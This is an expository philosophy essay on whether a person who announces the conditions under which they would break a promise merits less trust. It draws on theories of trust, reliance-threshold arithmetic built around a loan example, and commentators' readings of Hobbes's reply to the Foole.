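# Whether an agent's stated conditions for overriding its commitments undermine trust in it

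## The question and the ideas it needs

Promises, contracts, oaths and treaties let people act now on what others have committed to do later. Some people who make a commitment also say when they would break it, and their listeners must decide whether to trust them less for saying so. The best-known argument for trusting them less comes from Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that a man who declares it reasonable to break covenants cannot expect anyone to accept him as an ally. The common-sense reply is that nearly everyone would break a promise under some conditions, and a person who states those conditions is at least being honest about them. The dispute belongs to the philosophy of promising, but it also draws on game theory, which studies choices whose outcome depends on what other people choose, and on experiments about whom people trust.

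Suppose Ruth can lend £80 to an acquaintance who offers her £100 in a year. He could say "I will repay", "I will repay unless the bank fails" (meaning the bank that holds his savings), or "I will repay unless I judge something else more important". He could also say "I will repay" while privately intending to keep the money if he judged something else more important.

### What the borrower has undertaken

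Whichever sentence he picks, the borrower makes a commitment, which is an undertaking to act in a certain way, given so that others can count on it. Ruth is the relier, the person who must decide whether to act on his commitment. Philosophers disagree about what a relier receives, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) describes several views. For T. M. Scanlon, a promise gives assurance, and breaking it can wrong the other party even if she loses nothing else. Judith Jarvis Thomson treats it as an invitation to rely, which means planning around the promised act as well as expecting it. Others treat it as an invitation to trust, which involves some faith in the promisor's character. All of these matter to Ruth, because she wants to know that the money will come, will plan her year around it, and is judging the borrower's character.

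The bank clause makes his promise a conditional commitment, which applies only when its stated terms are met, so he doesn't break it by not acting when they aren't. If the bank fails and Ruth never gets her money, she is £80 poorer but he has kept his word. Plain promises are more like this than they look. Under John Rawls's rule of promising, a person who says "I promise to do X" is to do X "unless certain excusing conditions obtain", and few people would accuse a borrower of bad faith for missing the due date because he was in a coma. By mentioning the bank, the borrower adds one excuse to those Ruth already half accepts and puts it beyond dispute.

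"Unless I judge something else more important" is harder because it has two readings. He may mean it as a term of the deal, so that he owes Ruth nothing once he has made that judgement. Or he may mean that he will owe her £100 on the day whatever happens, but would default if something mattered more to him. In that case he has announced an override condition, which is a circumstance in which an agent says it would break a commitment that still applies. Ruth could find out which he meant by asking what he would owe her if he didn't pay on the day. If he would owe her an apology and the money later, he was describing an override, but if he would owe her nothing, he was describing a limit of the promise. A "stated exception" is a condition of either kind that the agent announces in advance.

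On either reading, the condition is also self-judged, meaning that it counts as met whenever the agent says so. Ruth cannot check what her borrower found important at the time the way she can check whether a bank has failed. Overrides don't have to be self-judged. If a man says "I will owe you the money regardless, but if my daughter needs an operation I will spend it on that," Ruth could verify with a phone call whether the condition was met.

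The borrower who keeps his reservation to himself has made a commitment that contains no exception. He would default in the same circumstances as the borrower who announces that his own judgement comes first. For now, the two men differ only in what Ruth has heard.

### Trust and mere reliance

Whether Ruth should trust either of them depends on what trust involves. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance by arguing that to trust people is to rely on their good will. After a poisoning scare, shoppers who no longer trust strangers may still rely on them to leave the food alone, because the strangers fear the new security guards. In another of her examples, Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have felt disappointed but not betrayed, because only someone who trusts can be betrayed.

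Good will is a disputed ingredient of trust because people trust strangers without presuming it, and a confidence trickster counts on his victim's good will without trusting him, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* notes. In 2014 Katherine Hawley proposed commitment instead. On her definition, which Tallant (2022) quotes in full in *Trusting What Ought to Happen*, Ruth trusts the borrower to repay if she believes he is committed to repaying and relies on him to honour that commitment. Someone who gets used to living on the leftovers of a colleague who always brings too much lunch is only relying on that colleague. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives Hawley's variation, in which the two enjoy eating together and discuss the next day's lunch. To the extent that these discussions amount to a commitment, the person who relies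 on the leftovers can reasonably feel betrayed and expect an apology if the colleague brings no extra food.

Hawley's account suits this question because an exception changes what the agent has committed to. She imagines two armed strangers who meet in a lawless desert where nobody has promised, even implicitly, to respect life and limb. If one shoots the other, he displays many vices, but not untrustworthiness. Ruth is in much the same position with regard to the debt if the bank fails, because the exception leaves the borrower with no commitment to betray. If he instead announced an override and then acts on it, he is still bound by the commitment, because the warning does not cancel it. Ruth loses £80 in both cases, but he breaks his word to her only when he acts on the override.

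Hawley defined distrust as believing that someone has a commitment but not relying on them to meet it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a counterexample from Jason D'Cruz, in which a financier buys insurance that pays out when borrowers default. The financier thinks the borrowers have a commitment to pay and does not rely on them to do so, but it seems wrong to say that he distrusts them. Tallant argues that distrust requires uncertainty. In his example, Marcy has poisoned Sam and has told Jack that she will lie about it. Because Jack knows what she will do, in Tallant's view he merely lacks trust in her to tell the truth and does not distrust her. If that is right, a borrower who says exactly when he would default cannot be distrusted on those occasions, though he could be if he left the conditions vague. Tallant's verdict on Marcy is open to doubt, however, because most people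 in Jack's place would be wary of her about much besides Sam.

The example is awkward because Tallant is writing about trust in a person to do one thing, while Jack is wary of Marcy herself. Hawley derived trust in a person from trust in particular acts, as "reliance on someone to fulfil whatever commitments she may have". Faulkner (2015), in *The Attitude of Trust is Basic*, instead derives trust in particular acts from trust in the person. On his view, a car owner skips the second quote because he trusts his mechanic, and that trust leads him to presume that this quote is honest. Faulkner also describes a man who refuses to hand over his car keys to someone set on an errand from which no good will come. The man does not do what the other trusted him to do, yet he acts as a trustworthy person would. Noonan (2021), in *No Trust is Hybrid*, replies that particular commitments can still explain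 the case, because a father who refuses his son the keys is meeting a commitment not to help the boy into danger. *Trust within Limits* takes a middle position, treating trust in a person within some domain, such as money, as the basic notion.

Ruth needs both notions but does not have to settle which is basic. She might be sure that a man will repay her £100 because his employer will deduct it from his wages, yet trust him with nothing else. She might also think well of a man and still expect him to default. A stated exception could therefore make her less confident of repayment without lowering her opinion of him, and could even raise that opinion. Hawley (2019), in *How to be trustworthy*, describes trustworthiness as avoiding unfulfilled commitments, which requires care about taking on new ones. By that standard, a man who could not pay after a bank failure does well to exclude bank failures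 from his promise.

Trust can be compatible with a self-judged condition, because Baier thinks that trusting someone normally gives them some discretion. A parent who sends a child to post a letter trusts him to bring it home if he finds the mailbox sealed. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple exceeds his discretion, however kindly he meant it. Discretion also creates the special danger of trust, because a person who abuses it can pass the result off as an honest mistake. Promises and contracts reduce this danger by spelling out what each side counts on. Baier calls this explicitness their beauty, and adds that they let suspicious strangers deal with each other at little risk. A borrower who reserves the right to judge whether something matters more than his promise keeps much of the discretion that the promise would have removed.

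### When relying is worth the risk

Ruth still has to decide whether to lend, and here some arithmetic helps. Let p be the probability that the borrower performs, g what Ruth gains if he keeps his word and l what she loses if he breaks it. If she lends, her average result is

p × g − (1 − p) × l.

If she keeps her money in her pocket, she gains and loses nothing. So lending is worthwhile when p × g is at least (1 − p) × l. Multiplying out and collecting the terms in p gives p × (g + l) ≥ l, and therefore

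p ≥ l / (g + l).

The right-hand side is the reliance threshold, the lowest probability of performance at which relying is worth the risk. Ruth stands to gain £20 and to lose £80, so g = 20, l = 80 and her threshold is 80/100, or 0.8. If the borrower has a 0.9 chance of repaying, Ruth gains £10 on average, but if the chance is 0.7, she loses £10 on average. These numbers are illustrative, and later calculations reuse them.

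The sociologist James Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, states the rule in terms of odds: place trust when p/(1 − p) exceeds the loss divided by the gain. Baier would call this "reliance" rather than "trust", since the rule doesn't concern good will. Coleman's example is a loan too. One Friday afternoon a Norwegian shipowner telephoned the London merchant bank Hambros and asked for £200,000 within half an hour, because a shipyard in Amsterdam would not release his vessel without payment. The manager arranged it in minutes, without a contract or any paperwork. He knew exactly how much the bank could lose, but could only guess what the shipowner's future business was worth. If he put that at £10,000, the probability of repayment, p, had to exceed 200,000/210,000, or about 0.95, to justify the loan.

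A threshold that high leaves little room for exceptions. Ruth has more room, but how much depends on the chance of repayment she starts with. If an exception lowers it from 0.95 to 0.85, she still lends, but if it lowers it from 0.85 to 0.75, she doesn't.

The bank clause lets the borrower keep his word without paying, so Ruth has to use the probability that he pays. Suppose the bank has a one in twenty chance of failing and the borrower pays nine times in ten if it survives. The probability that Ruth gets her money back is then 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855, which is just enough. She loses the same £80 whether the bank fails or the man absconds, so an excused default and a broken promise count equally in the calculation, even if she would feel differently about them.

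James (2001), in *On the Reliability of Trusting*, complains that Coleman's rule takes p as given without explaining how anyone arrives at it, and that it offers the relier no alternative except walking away, when real people can monitor or insure. Some of this is easy to add. If Ruth could earn a safe £5 elsewhere, lending would need an expected gain above £5, and her threshold would rise to 0.85. If the borrower left a £40 watch with her as security, she would risk only £40, and the threshold would fall to two thirds. The rule also assumes a relier who neither likes nor dislikes risk, and someone who could not afford to lose £80 should set a higher threshold. It is harder to add an account of how the relier arrives at p, and stated exceptions bear on that estimate.

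### Three questions about a stated exception

Coleman observes that people look for information to move their estimate of p clear of the point where the decision could go either way. A borrower who mentions an exception gives Ruth such information, but it can matter to her for quite different reasons.

*Does the exception make performance less likely?* That depends on what the borrower would do and what is likely to happen, whether or not he mentions it. The exception may make little difference if his bank is sound or if he thinks almost nothing outranks a debt. The answer also depends on whom we compare him with. A borrower who reserves his own judgement is a worse risk than one who would repay no matter what, but he may be no worse than one who has the same reservation and doesn't mention it.

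*Does stating the condition reveal something about the agent?* Ruth cannot see a borrower's intentions, so she has to rely on what he says. What she should infer from his statement depends on which kinds of borrower would have made it and on what she would have assumed if he had said nothing.

*Does stating it change how the agent or others behave?* Saying something can have effects that merely thinking it does not. Once he has said the words, the borrower might find it easier to default, or he might feel that he has no excuses left. Ruth might ask for the watch. Faulkner borrows Bernard Williams's remark that nobody is likely to take comfort from a person who says "I promise not to murder you". Noonan similarly points out that a husband can trust his wife not to have an affair without causing trouble, unless he tells her so.

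## Hobbes's case against admitting reasons to break covenants

Hobbes considers Ruth's problem for people who are much worse off than she is, because they have no government or courts and any of them may attack any other. He calls this a state of war, and argues that a man who declares it reasonable to break his word will have to face it alone. The argument takes only a few lines of *Leviathan*, but it depends on earlier definitions and on Hobbes's list of circumstances in which people need not keep their covenants.

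### What a covenant gives away

Hobbes sets out the definitions in chapter 14, in Part I of the book. Where nobody governs, each person has the liberty to do whatever he judges necessary to stay alive. Hobbes calls this liberty the right of nature. Nobody is safe while everyone keeps that right in full, so each person can conclude by reasoning that he should give up part of it if the others will too. Hobbes calls such conclusions about how to avoid destruction "laws of nature". Anyone can reach them, and no ruler has to issue them.

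Someone who gives up a right has an obligation not to take it back. Two people who transfer rights to each other make a contract, and the contract is a covenant if at least one of them will do his part later and must be trusted until then. Ruth's loan is a covenant on the borrower's side, because she hands over £80 today and he has a year to repay.

Hobbes's third law of nature is "that men perform their covenants made". It opens chapter 15, *Of Other Laws of Nature* in Standard Ebooks' modern-spelling edition, where Hobbes also defines injustice as the failure to perform a covenant. In the lecture notes *HOBBES IV*, Darwall (2008) distinguishes having an obligation to keep a covenant from having good reason to keep it. The obligation follows from the definitions, while the third law is Hobbes's separate claim that a person who has made a covenant has good reason to keep it.

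Hobbes cannot rest his case on people's respect for their own promises, since he thinks nothing is easier to break than a man's word. In his view, people keep covenants because they fear the consequences of breaking them. A few also take pride in not needing to break their word, but he considers them too rare to count on, especially among those who pursue wealth, command or pleasure. So he has to show that keeping covenants is in a person's interest.

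### The Foole's objection

Hobbes gives the opposing case to a character he calls the Foole. *Thomas Hobbes' Response to the Fool* (Corsa 2011) points out that readers in 1651 would have recognised the fool of Psalm 14, who says in his heart that there is no God. Hobbes's Foole says in his heart that there is no justice, "and sometimes also with his tongue". He admits that covenants exist and that people call it injustice to break them, but he doubts whether injustice is always unreasonable, given that each person must look after his own survival and contentment.

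Corsa breaks the Foole's reasoning into two premises. The first is that a person can sometimes reasonably believe that breaking a covenant would benefit him. The second is that when he can reasonably believe this, it is reasonable for him to break it. Hobbes seems to grant the second premise, because his reply treats "against reason" as meaning "against a person's benefit". He therefore has to deny the first premise and argue that no one could reasonably expect to gain from a breach.

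The Foole's example, which makes this hard to deny, is a man who can win a kingdom by breaking faith and will then be too powerful for anyone to hurt him. The ancients believed that Jupiter had deposed his father, Saturn, yet they still worshipped him as the avenger of injustice. The jurist Edward Coke described a similar case in English law. He wrote that if the heir to the crown stood condemned for treason, the crown would still pass to him and the condemnation would lapse at that instant. An heir who killed his father to get the throne could therefore expect the law to clear him.

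Before answering the Foole, Hobbes sets aside promises between two people who have no security that either will perform, because he doesn't count these as covenants. That leaves cases in which one party has already performed, or in which a power exists to make him perform. Darwall takes this to mean that the other side's performance is not in doubt. The Foole therefore resembles a borrower who already has Ruth's £80 and wonders why he should pay £100 for something he has already received, rather than a man who is afraid to go first.

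Kiesselbach (2010), in *Hobbes's Struggle with Contractual Obligation*, notes that Hobbes's reply to the Foole is almost entirely about cases where the other party has already performed. The Foole has most to gain from breaking a covenant in these cases, but if everyone expected such breaches, few people would perform first. Vanderschraaf (2009), in *The Invisible Foole*, illustrates this with David Hume's example of two farmers who would both profit from helping each other harvest. One farmer's corn ripens a day after his neighbour's. He expects no help tomorrow from a neighbour whose harvest is already in, so he doesn't help today, and both lose their harvests.

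### The reply and its premises

Hobbes answers that a lucky outcome doesn't make an act reasonable, and that nobody survives a state of war without allies. People who knew that a man thought it reasonable to deceive his allies would not accept him as one. He could gain allies only through their mistakes, and he cannot plan his safety around those. Breaking covenants therefore puts his life at risk, which reason forbids most firmly.

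The Foole can accept the premise about luck, which few people would dispute. A man who bets his rent on a horse at fifty to one has acted foolishly even if the horse wins. But the Foole only recommends breaches that a person can reasonably expect to benefit from. As Kiesselbach notes, Hobbes needs the further claim that a breach can never be expected to benefit the person who commits it, and the premise about luck doesn't establish this. The Foole can even use the premise in his own defense. If his breach was almost certain to stay hidden and a freak accident exposed it, the exposure would not prove that he had reasoned badly. Hobbes applies the premise to the kingdom, arguing that a rebel cannot reasonably expect to succeed, and that if he does succeed, he teaches others to take the throne from him in the same way. This is a sensible warning to most rebels, though it depends on how strong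 the king is.

The premise about allies is plausible for the state of war, where even a strong man is vulnerable when he sleeps. It is weaker in a settled country, where a man nobody will lend to can still call the police when someone robs him. Some people also don't need allies for long. Robson (2015), in *Two Psychological Defenses of Hobbes's Claim Against the "Fool"*, imagines a man with three months to live who can secretly cheat on a contract and spend the money on something he finds deeply meaningful. Robson, who largely sides with Hobbes, concedes that this man's choice looks reasonable.

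The next premise bears directly on stated exceptions. Hobbes writes that "he which declares he thinks it reason to deceive those that help him" can count on nothing but his own strength. People join a confederation because each expects from the others the same defence that he gives them. This man has told them that he will deceive them when it benefits him, and it may well benefit him most during an attack, when they most need his help. Trusting him wrongly would also do enormous harm. If an ally's betrayal would do 99 times as much harm as his loyalty would do good, the reliance threshold is 99/(1 + 99), or 0.99, and hardly anyone who declared such a view could meet it.

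Ruth's threshold is only 0.8. If she knew that her borrower would be tempted to default one time in ten and would repay the other nine, lending to him would not be a mistake, even though he had told her he would default when it suited him. So the premise holds when the stakes are high or the exception is wide, and Hobbes chose a case with both features. The exception is about as wide as it can be, because the man he describes would deceive his helpers whenever he profited by it.

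Hobbes extends the point from the man who says this to the man who breaks a covenant and "consequently declareth" the same opinion. That is true of some breaches, but a few paragraphs later Hobbes says that a righteous man does not lose his title through one or a few unjust actions done in sudden passion or by mistake. A borrower who panics, defaults and is ashamed of it has not declared that defaulting is reasonable. In this respect an open declaration can be worse evidence about a man than a single breach, because his allies learn from it how he means to decide in future. A man whose breach nobody discovers has declared nothing to anyone, and commentators disagree about whether Hobbes's reply works against a Foole who keeps his opinion to himself. Hobbes dropped the lines about declaring by breach from the Latin edition of 1668, and Kiesselbach suspects he had seen how much his argument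 depended on the breaker being found out.

Finally, the Foole can sometimes rely on other people's errors, because some errors are predictable. Hobbes is right that this would be an uncomfortable way to live, since the Foole's companions might see their danger any day and throw him out. But a swindler in a seaside town doesn't have to know which visitors will believe him, as long as enough of them do. If reasonable expectation is the test of an action, as Hobbes maintains, then the Foole may act on a reasonable estimate of how often people make mistakes.

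### How likely and how costly is exclusion?

The natural way to rescue Hobbes's reply is to weigh what the Foole gains now against what he might lose later. Vanderschraaf reads both Hobbes and Hume this way. A man who breaks a covenant keeps what he took, but people who know what he did will refuse to perform in later covenants with him, and he loses far more than he gained.

Suppose that Ruth's borrower saves £100 by defaulting, and that if people find out, nobody will ever lend to him or go into business with him again. Say this exclusion would cost him £10,000 over his life, and call the probability of discovery q. On average a default is worth

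£100 − q × £10,000.

The gain equals the expected loss when q is 0.01. If q is 0.02, he gets away with it 98 times in 100 but still loses £100 on average, because a hundred defaults would bring in £10,000 and lead to two exclusions costing £20,000 in total. Hobbes needs cases like this, where a breach is a bad choice even though it nearly always succeeds.

If he can hide the same default well enough that the chance of discovery falls to one in two hundred, and nothing else changes, it gains him £50 on average. Robson quotes a general version of this objection from Gregory Kavka, a well-known modern commentator on Hobbes, who says that right reason will favour the violation if discovery is unlikely enough and the gain large enough. Corsa imagines a breach that is very likely to bring a large reward and carries only a small chance of minor consequences. In the formula, both q and the loss,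 set at £10,000 above, would then be small.

A man who keeps defaulting can expect to come out ahead even though he will probably be caught eventually, so repetition alone does not save the argument. If his chance of being caught is one in two hundred each time, he can expect to default about two hundred times before he is caught, saving £20,000 and then losing £10,000. Repetition hurts him only if each breach makes the next one easier to detect, or if it makes him careless. Robson argues that it does make people careless, because those who break many covenants stop feeling guilty and go on to break more.

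Hobbes could also object that no gain makes up for exclusion, because in the state of war a man without allies dies. But if no gain could justify even a small risk of death, it would be unreasonable to keep a covenant that required crossing a river to deliver a payment. The Foole can also appeal to survival. He chose a kingdom as his example because a king is safer than a subject, so breaking faith might improve a man's chances of staying alive.

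### Choosing a rule instead of an act

The calculation above treats each breach separately, and commentators disagree about whether Hobbes intended this. On what Darwall calls the expected-good interpretation, Hobbes did intend it, and held that breaking a covenant may turn out to be in a person's interest but never maximises the good he can expect, given what he could know at the time. Robson places Jean Hampton among those who think that, for Hobbes, self-interest never conflicts with keeping covenants. The calculation shows that this reading commits Hobbes to a strong factual claim, which a single breach with a high enough gain and a low enough risk would refute.

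Kavka, who had stated the objection himself, proposed a different reading in which Hobbes's agents choose rules to live by instead of deciding about each covenant separately. When disaster is possible and the evidence is poor, a prudent person distrusts his own calculations. Darwall compares the situation to playing Russian roulette for prizes with a gun that has many chambers. If the gun has a thousand chambers, a player may think the prize well worth the risk of a single pull. But if he pulls the trigger a thousand times, spinning the cylinder each time, he has about a 63 per cent chance of dying. He has even more reason not to start if he doubts his ability to count the chambers.

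The borrower's example shows why poor evidence matters. Suppose he cannot tell whether his chance of discovery is 0.5% or 2%, and thinks the two equally likely. His average chance is then 1.25%, and defaulting loses him £25 on average, even though it would have been profitable if he had known that the lower figure was correct. People who want money are also inclined to believe the lower figure. A rule against defaulting protects him from that bias, though it also makes him miss a few breaches that would have been profitable.

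A second argument for the rule concerns how others see him. Darwall points out that if people can find evidence of how someone makes decisions, the only dependable way to get a reputation as a covenant-keeper may be to be one. Corsa develops a similar argument from David Boonin-Vail, that an unjust person's companions eventually recognise his disposition and treat him terribly. Both arguments are stronger for small groups that live together for years than for strangers who trade once. Frank Lovett also moves away from single acts in *Hobbes's reply to the fool and the prudence of self-binding*, where he reads the reply as a claim Hobbes never fully worked out.

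The Foole can have rules too, which is a difficulty for any such reading. He might resolve to keep every covenant except when the gain is vast and discovery is almost impossible. He would then behave like an honest man nearly all the time, and his companions would notice little difference. A defender of Hobbes has to say that the Foole would misjudge when the exception applied, which is often but not necessarily true. Darwall ends his notes with a related puzzle about a man who is convinced that it is best to be someone who inflexibly keeps covenants, and equally convinced that he would do best to violate this one. It isn't obvious that the first conviction gives him a reason to ignore the second.

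Robson tries to strengthen Hobbes's conclusion by adding harms that a covenant-breaker suffers even if he is never found out, such as guilt and an unbearably bleak view of how far other people can be trusted. If the borrower would pay £60 to be rid of the guilt, the £50 he expected to gain from a well-hidden default becomes a loss of £10. Robson claims only that this makes breaking covenants irrational for more people than Hobbes's argument does, and it would not persuade a careful man who felt no guilt.

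Gilboa (2000), in *Hobbes' Reply to the Fool*, criticises both Kavka's and Hampton's reconstructions but still concludes that Hobbes was right to call covenant-keeping rational. Anyone who rejects both reconstructions without siding with the Foole needs another explanation of why a safe and very profitable breach would be unreasonable, and Hobbes's reply does not contain one.

### The grounds on which Hobbes lets people off

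Hobbes does not think that people must always keep their covenants. In chapter 14 he says that performance or forgiveness frees a person from a covenant, and that some covenants are void, meaning that they never imposed an obligation or no longer do.

Hobbes holds that in the state of nature, a covenant of mutual trust that neither party has yet performed becomes void "upon any reasonable suspicion" (in modern spelling). Whoever went first would have no assurance that the other would follow, and might be handing himself over to an enemy. But he insists that the fear must come from something that happens after the covenant, such as a new fact or a sign that the other party does not intend to perform. If two households agree to guard each other's stores starting next week, and one then sees the other preparing a raid, it need not send its guard. It cannot excuse itself by saying that neighbours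 are never reliable, because it knew that when it agreed. In chapter 15 Hobbes uses similar reasoning against people who think they may break faith with heretics. If a man's fault is enough to cancel a covenant with him, it should have been enough to prevent them from making it.

Under this rule, a declaration like the Foole's can itself free the other party from a covenant. If one household announces after the agreement that it thinks it reasonable to cheat its helpers, it has given a sign of its will not to perform, and the other household is free. If it said so beforehand, the other household cannot use the remark to get out, because it knew of the remark when it agreed. So, at least where no government enforces the agreement, the effect of a stated exception depends on when the agent states it.

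Hobbes saw that the rule also has a weakness. In the state of nature each person judges for himself whether his fears are justified, so anyone who wants to escape a covenant can say he has become afraid. According to course notes from Pomona College, covenants in the state of nature are usually, but not always, invalid. Hobbes's remedy is a common power that can compel both sides. Once it exists, fear that the other party will not perform is no longer reasonable, and whoever agreed to perform first must do so. For disputes about what someone did or whether it was a breach, he wants the parties to accept an arbitrator, because "no man is a fit arbitrator in his own cause".

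Hobbes holds that a covenant not to defend oneself against force is void from the start, with or without a government. People give up rights to gain something, above all security, so nobody can be understood to have given up the right to resist death, wounds or imprisonment. A man may covenant, "Unless I do this, kill me," but he cannot covenant not to resist when others come to kill him. Armed men lead criminals to execution even though the criminals had consented to the law that condemned them, and Hobbes takes this as evidence that everyone knows a covenant not to resist is void.

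Neither ground gives a person a reason to break a covenant, because he has no obligation to break in either case. On Hobbes's account, having an obligation means having given a right away. The man who defends himself never gave away his right to do so, and the household that discovers a planned raid no longer has an obligation to send its guard. The Foole, by contrast, grants that his covenant is valid and that breaking it is unjust, but proposes to break it anyway. His exception is an override condition, while Hobbes's are limits on what a covenant can oblige anyone to do. Kavka's vocabulary, which Vanderschraaf adopts, makes this distinction slightly less clear. Kavka calls it a "defensive violation" when someone fails to comply because he expects others not to, and an "offensive violation" when someone takes advantage of people who do comply. In Hobbes's terms, however, a household that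 withholds its guard after the covenant has become void does not violate it.

Even with these limits, Hobbes holds that a promise made out of fear can bind. A prisoner of war who promises a ransom in return for his life must pay it once his captors have let him go. A man who promises money to a thief must also pay, until the civil law discharges him. Both were afraid when they promised, so their fear is not new, and both have received what they bargained for. If the prisoner now argues that he is safe and would be better off keeping the money, he is reasoning like the Foole.

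The two kinds of exception are harder to distinguish if self-preservation is the only reason to keep covenants. A breach that made a man safer would then seem to have the same justification as resisting an attacker. Some commentators avoid this problem by taking Hobbes to believe that binding oneself is enough to create an unconditional moral obligation. Eggers (2009), in *Liberty and contractual obligation in Hobbes*, attributes this view to Brian Barry, D. D. Raphael and Bernd Ludwig, and criticises it. Darwall instead appeals to Kavka's rule. Someone who accepts the rule stops using his own judgement of his interests to decide whether to keep a covenant, and this is what it means for him to have laid down part of his right of nature. On that reading, a borrower who says "I will repay unless I judge something else more important" is trying to keep the liberty that a covenant gives up.

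The rule Darwall describes also has an exception, which lets people break a covenant when keeping it threatens their lives. Hobbes can allow this because another law in chapter 15 forbids anyone who makes peace to reserve a right that he would not let everyone else reserve. People can all keep the right of self-defence and still form an alliance, provided they don't ask one another to die on purpose, but they could not form one if everybody reserved the right to deceive the others whenever it benefited them. A man who told his allies that he would resist anyone who came to kill him would therefore give them no new reason to turn him away, since each of them would do the same.

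## Whether the argument reaches those who hide their exceptions

The allies in Hobbes's reply turn a man away because they know he thinks it reasonable to deceive them. If he held the same opinion but never mentioned it, they would have no grounds for refusing him. One of Ruth's borrowers hides his reservation in this way, saying "I will repay" while privately intending to keep the money if something else seemed more important. He is as likely to default as the man who announces the same reservation, so a good argument for keeping covenants ought to apply to both. Commentators disagree about whether Hobbes's argument does, and about whether Hobbes wanted it to.

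### The Foole who speaks and the Foole who keeps quiet

Hoekstra (1997), in *Hobbes and the Foole*, argued that Hobbes was mainly concerned with an "Explicit Foole", who tells people that injustice can be reasonable, not a "Silent Foole", who only thinks so. He added a "Flagrant Foole", who breaks faith so openly that he need not announce what he believes. As Kiesselbach summarises this reading, Hobbes wanted to show only that it is irrational to declare an intention to break covenants, or to act in a way that amounts to declaring it. Hobbes's remark that a lucky outcome doesn't make an act reasonable then becomes central. The Foole hopes to profit when people mistakenly accept a known covenant-breaker, and Hobbes answers that people do make this mistake but nobody should rely on it.

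The wording of the reply supports Hoekstra, because Hobbes writes about a man who "declares" his opinion and describes the Foole as "seriously alleging" his doctrine. The reading also fits Hobbes's remark elsewhere in *Leviathan* that a man's secret thoughts run over all things "without shame or blame", but that he must use judgement about what he says aloud. Springborg (2010) acknowledges this fit in *Hobbes's Fool the Insipiens, and the Tyrant-King*, but rejects the reading. Hoekstra also points out that the English word "fool" comes from the Latin *follis*, a bellows or windbag, which suits Hobbes's dislike of the orators he blamed for rebellions. The Foole's own example also supports the reading, since a man can hardly win a kingdom unnoticed, although an heir might poison his father in secret.

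Peter Hayes replied to Hoekstra in 1999 that "the only fool worth arguing against is the silent one" (quoted in Robson). Hobbes's text also supports this view, since the Foole speaks in his heart first and only "sometimes also with his tongue". Springborg objects that Hoekstra makes the Foole who speaks aloud the main character, though Hobbes mentions speaking aloud second. She adds that Hobbes never uses the word *follis*. In the Latin *Leviathan* he calls the Foole *insipiens*, the Latin Bible's word for the fool who denies God, and Springborg takes this word to mean a madman.

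Hoekstra knew that the Latin edition leaves out the lines about declaring by breach, and he treated the change as a slight adjustment to a modest argument. But the cut is strange if declaring was the offence Hobbes had in mind. Kiesselbach also points to later passages in the same chapter about motives. Hobbes says that an unrighteous man does not become righteous by acting justly, because his will follows "the apparent benefit of what he is to do". He adds that an act can conform to the laws of nature and still breach them if the person's purpose was against the law. Both remarks apply to the silent borrower even in a year when he happens to pay.

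Hobbes condemns the silent Foole but gives him no reason to change that he would accept. Kiesselbach regards Hobbes's remarks about motive as slips, because they assume a reason for being just other than self-interest, and Hobbes's official doctrine provides none. He also observes that Hobbes never considers what to tell a covenant-breaker who is safe from detection. Hoekstra's reading fits the wording of Hobbes's reply better than Hayes's, but Hayes is right that the silent Foole is the one who needs an answer.

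### An argument for saying nothing

On Hoekstra's reading, Hobbes does not claim that every breach is imprudent. But if only a declaration makes the Foole unreasonable, he can avoid the charge by keeping quiet. Of Ruth's two borrowers, only the candid one has done anything that Hobbes warns against. Hoekstra seems willing to accept much of this. According to Robson, he attributes to Hobbes the view that when a person's interest conflicts with his covenant, he should follow his interest. A man who accepted the argument in this form would become more discreet but no more faithful, so Ruth would suffer just as many defaults with less warning.

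Hobbes might still have valued this, because his book is about preventing civil war. Springborg reports Hoekstra's point that flagrant breaches, particularly by powerful people, encourage others to break their contracts and wear away respect for the law. An opinion that a man keeps to himself cannot spread in that way, so a government that silenced its Fooles might end up with fewer of them. But this would not help Ruth if she had already lent money to one.

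Robson distinguishes silent from speaking Fooles slightly differently. His "overt Fool" openly says either that he will break covenants he has already made when it suits him, or that he will make covenants but keep the option of breaking them. The borrower who tells Ruth that he will repay unless he judges something else more important is close to the second kind. Robson thinks such announcements are so plainly imprudent that Hobbes had no need to argue against them, so he concentrates on the "covert Fool" instead. He reasons that if secret covenant-breaking is irrational, open covenant-breaking must be more so, because announcing the policy can only make it less prudent. This inference assumes that the announcement brings the speaker no benefit, and it would fail if listeners gave him credit for his honesty.

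### Breaches that nobody can trace

Vanderschraaf tests Hobbes's reply by imagining a Foole whose breaches cannot harm his reputation. In Plato's *Republic*, a Lydian shepherd finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to kill the king and take his place. Vanderschraaf gives the Foole this ring and the power to look like someone else. This "Invisible Foole" could borrow Ruth's £80 while looking like a neighbour and vanish before the year was out, and Ruth would blame the neighbour. Real people can come close to this by wearing a mask on a dark street or using a stolen credit card number.

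Without the ring, Hobbes's reply works if the Foole expects to make enough covenants. Suppose that everyone in a community performs for partners with a clean record and refuses to perform for anyone who has cheated. In Vanderschraaf's model, each covenant that both sides keep is worth 1 to each of them, and cheating a partner who performs is worth 1 + g. A Foole who cheats at the start gets 1 + g once and nothing afterwards, while someone who always keeps faith gets 1 every time. Cheating is therefore a mistake for anyone who expects to make more than 1 + g covenants. For example, if cheating is worth five times as much as keeping a covenant, the Foole should keep faith as long as he expects to make more than five covenants.

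Most people in a settled community could expect that many, so the reply looks strong, but it depends on what is common knowledge, meaning what everyone knows, knows that everyone else knows, and so on. Vanderschraaf takes one difficulty from Kavka and the philosopher Brian Skyrms. Suppose it is common knowledge that nobody will live to make more than a million covenants. In the millionth, neither party has any future dealings to protect, so both would cheat. Since everyone can foresee this, they would gain nothing by behaving well in the covenant before it, and would cheat in that one too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier covenant, back to the first. But it can't start unless the parties have common knowledge of an upper limit, which they usually lack outside game theory.

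People may also fail to shun covenant-breakers because they don't know who the covenant-breakers are. Vanderschraaf describes a computer model by Richard Gaylord and Louis D'Andria in which agents who met exchanged lists of known cheats. Over time, agents who shunned cheats did better than the cheats, but nobody in the model lied about who belonged on a list. When Vanderschraaf let the cheats add their victims' names, the cheats did better than the honest agents, who had begun to punish innocent people. Gossip alone may therefore fail against a Foole who slanders the people he robs. Lenders do better with credit bureaus, which collect their reports in a shared record, though a bureau also fails if too many reports are false.

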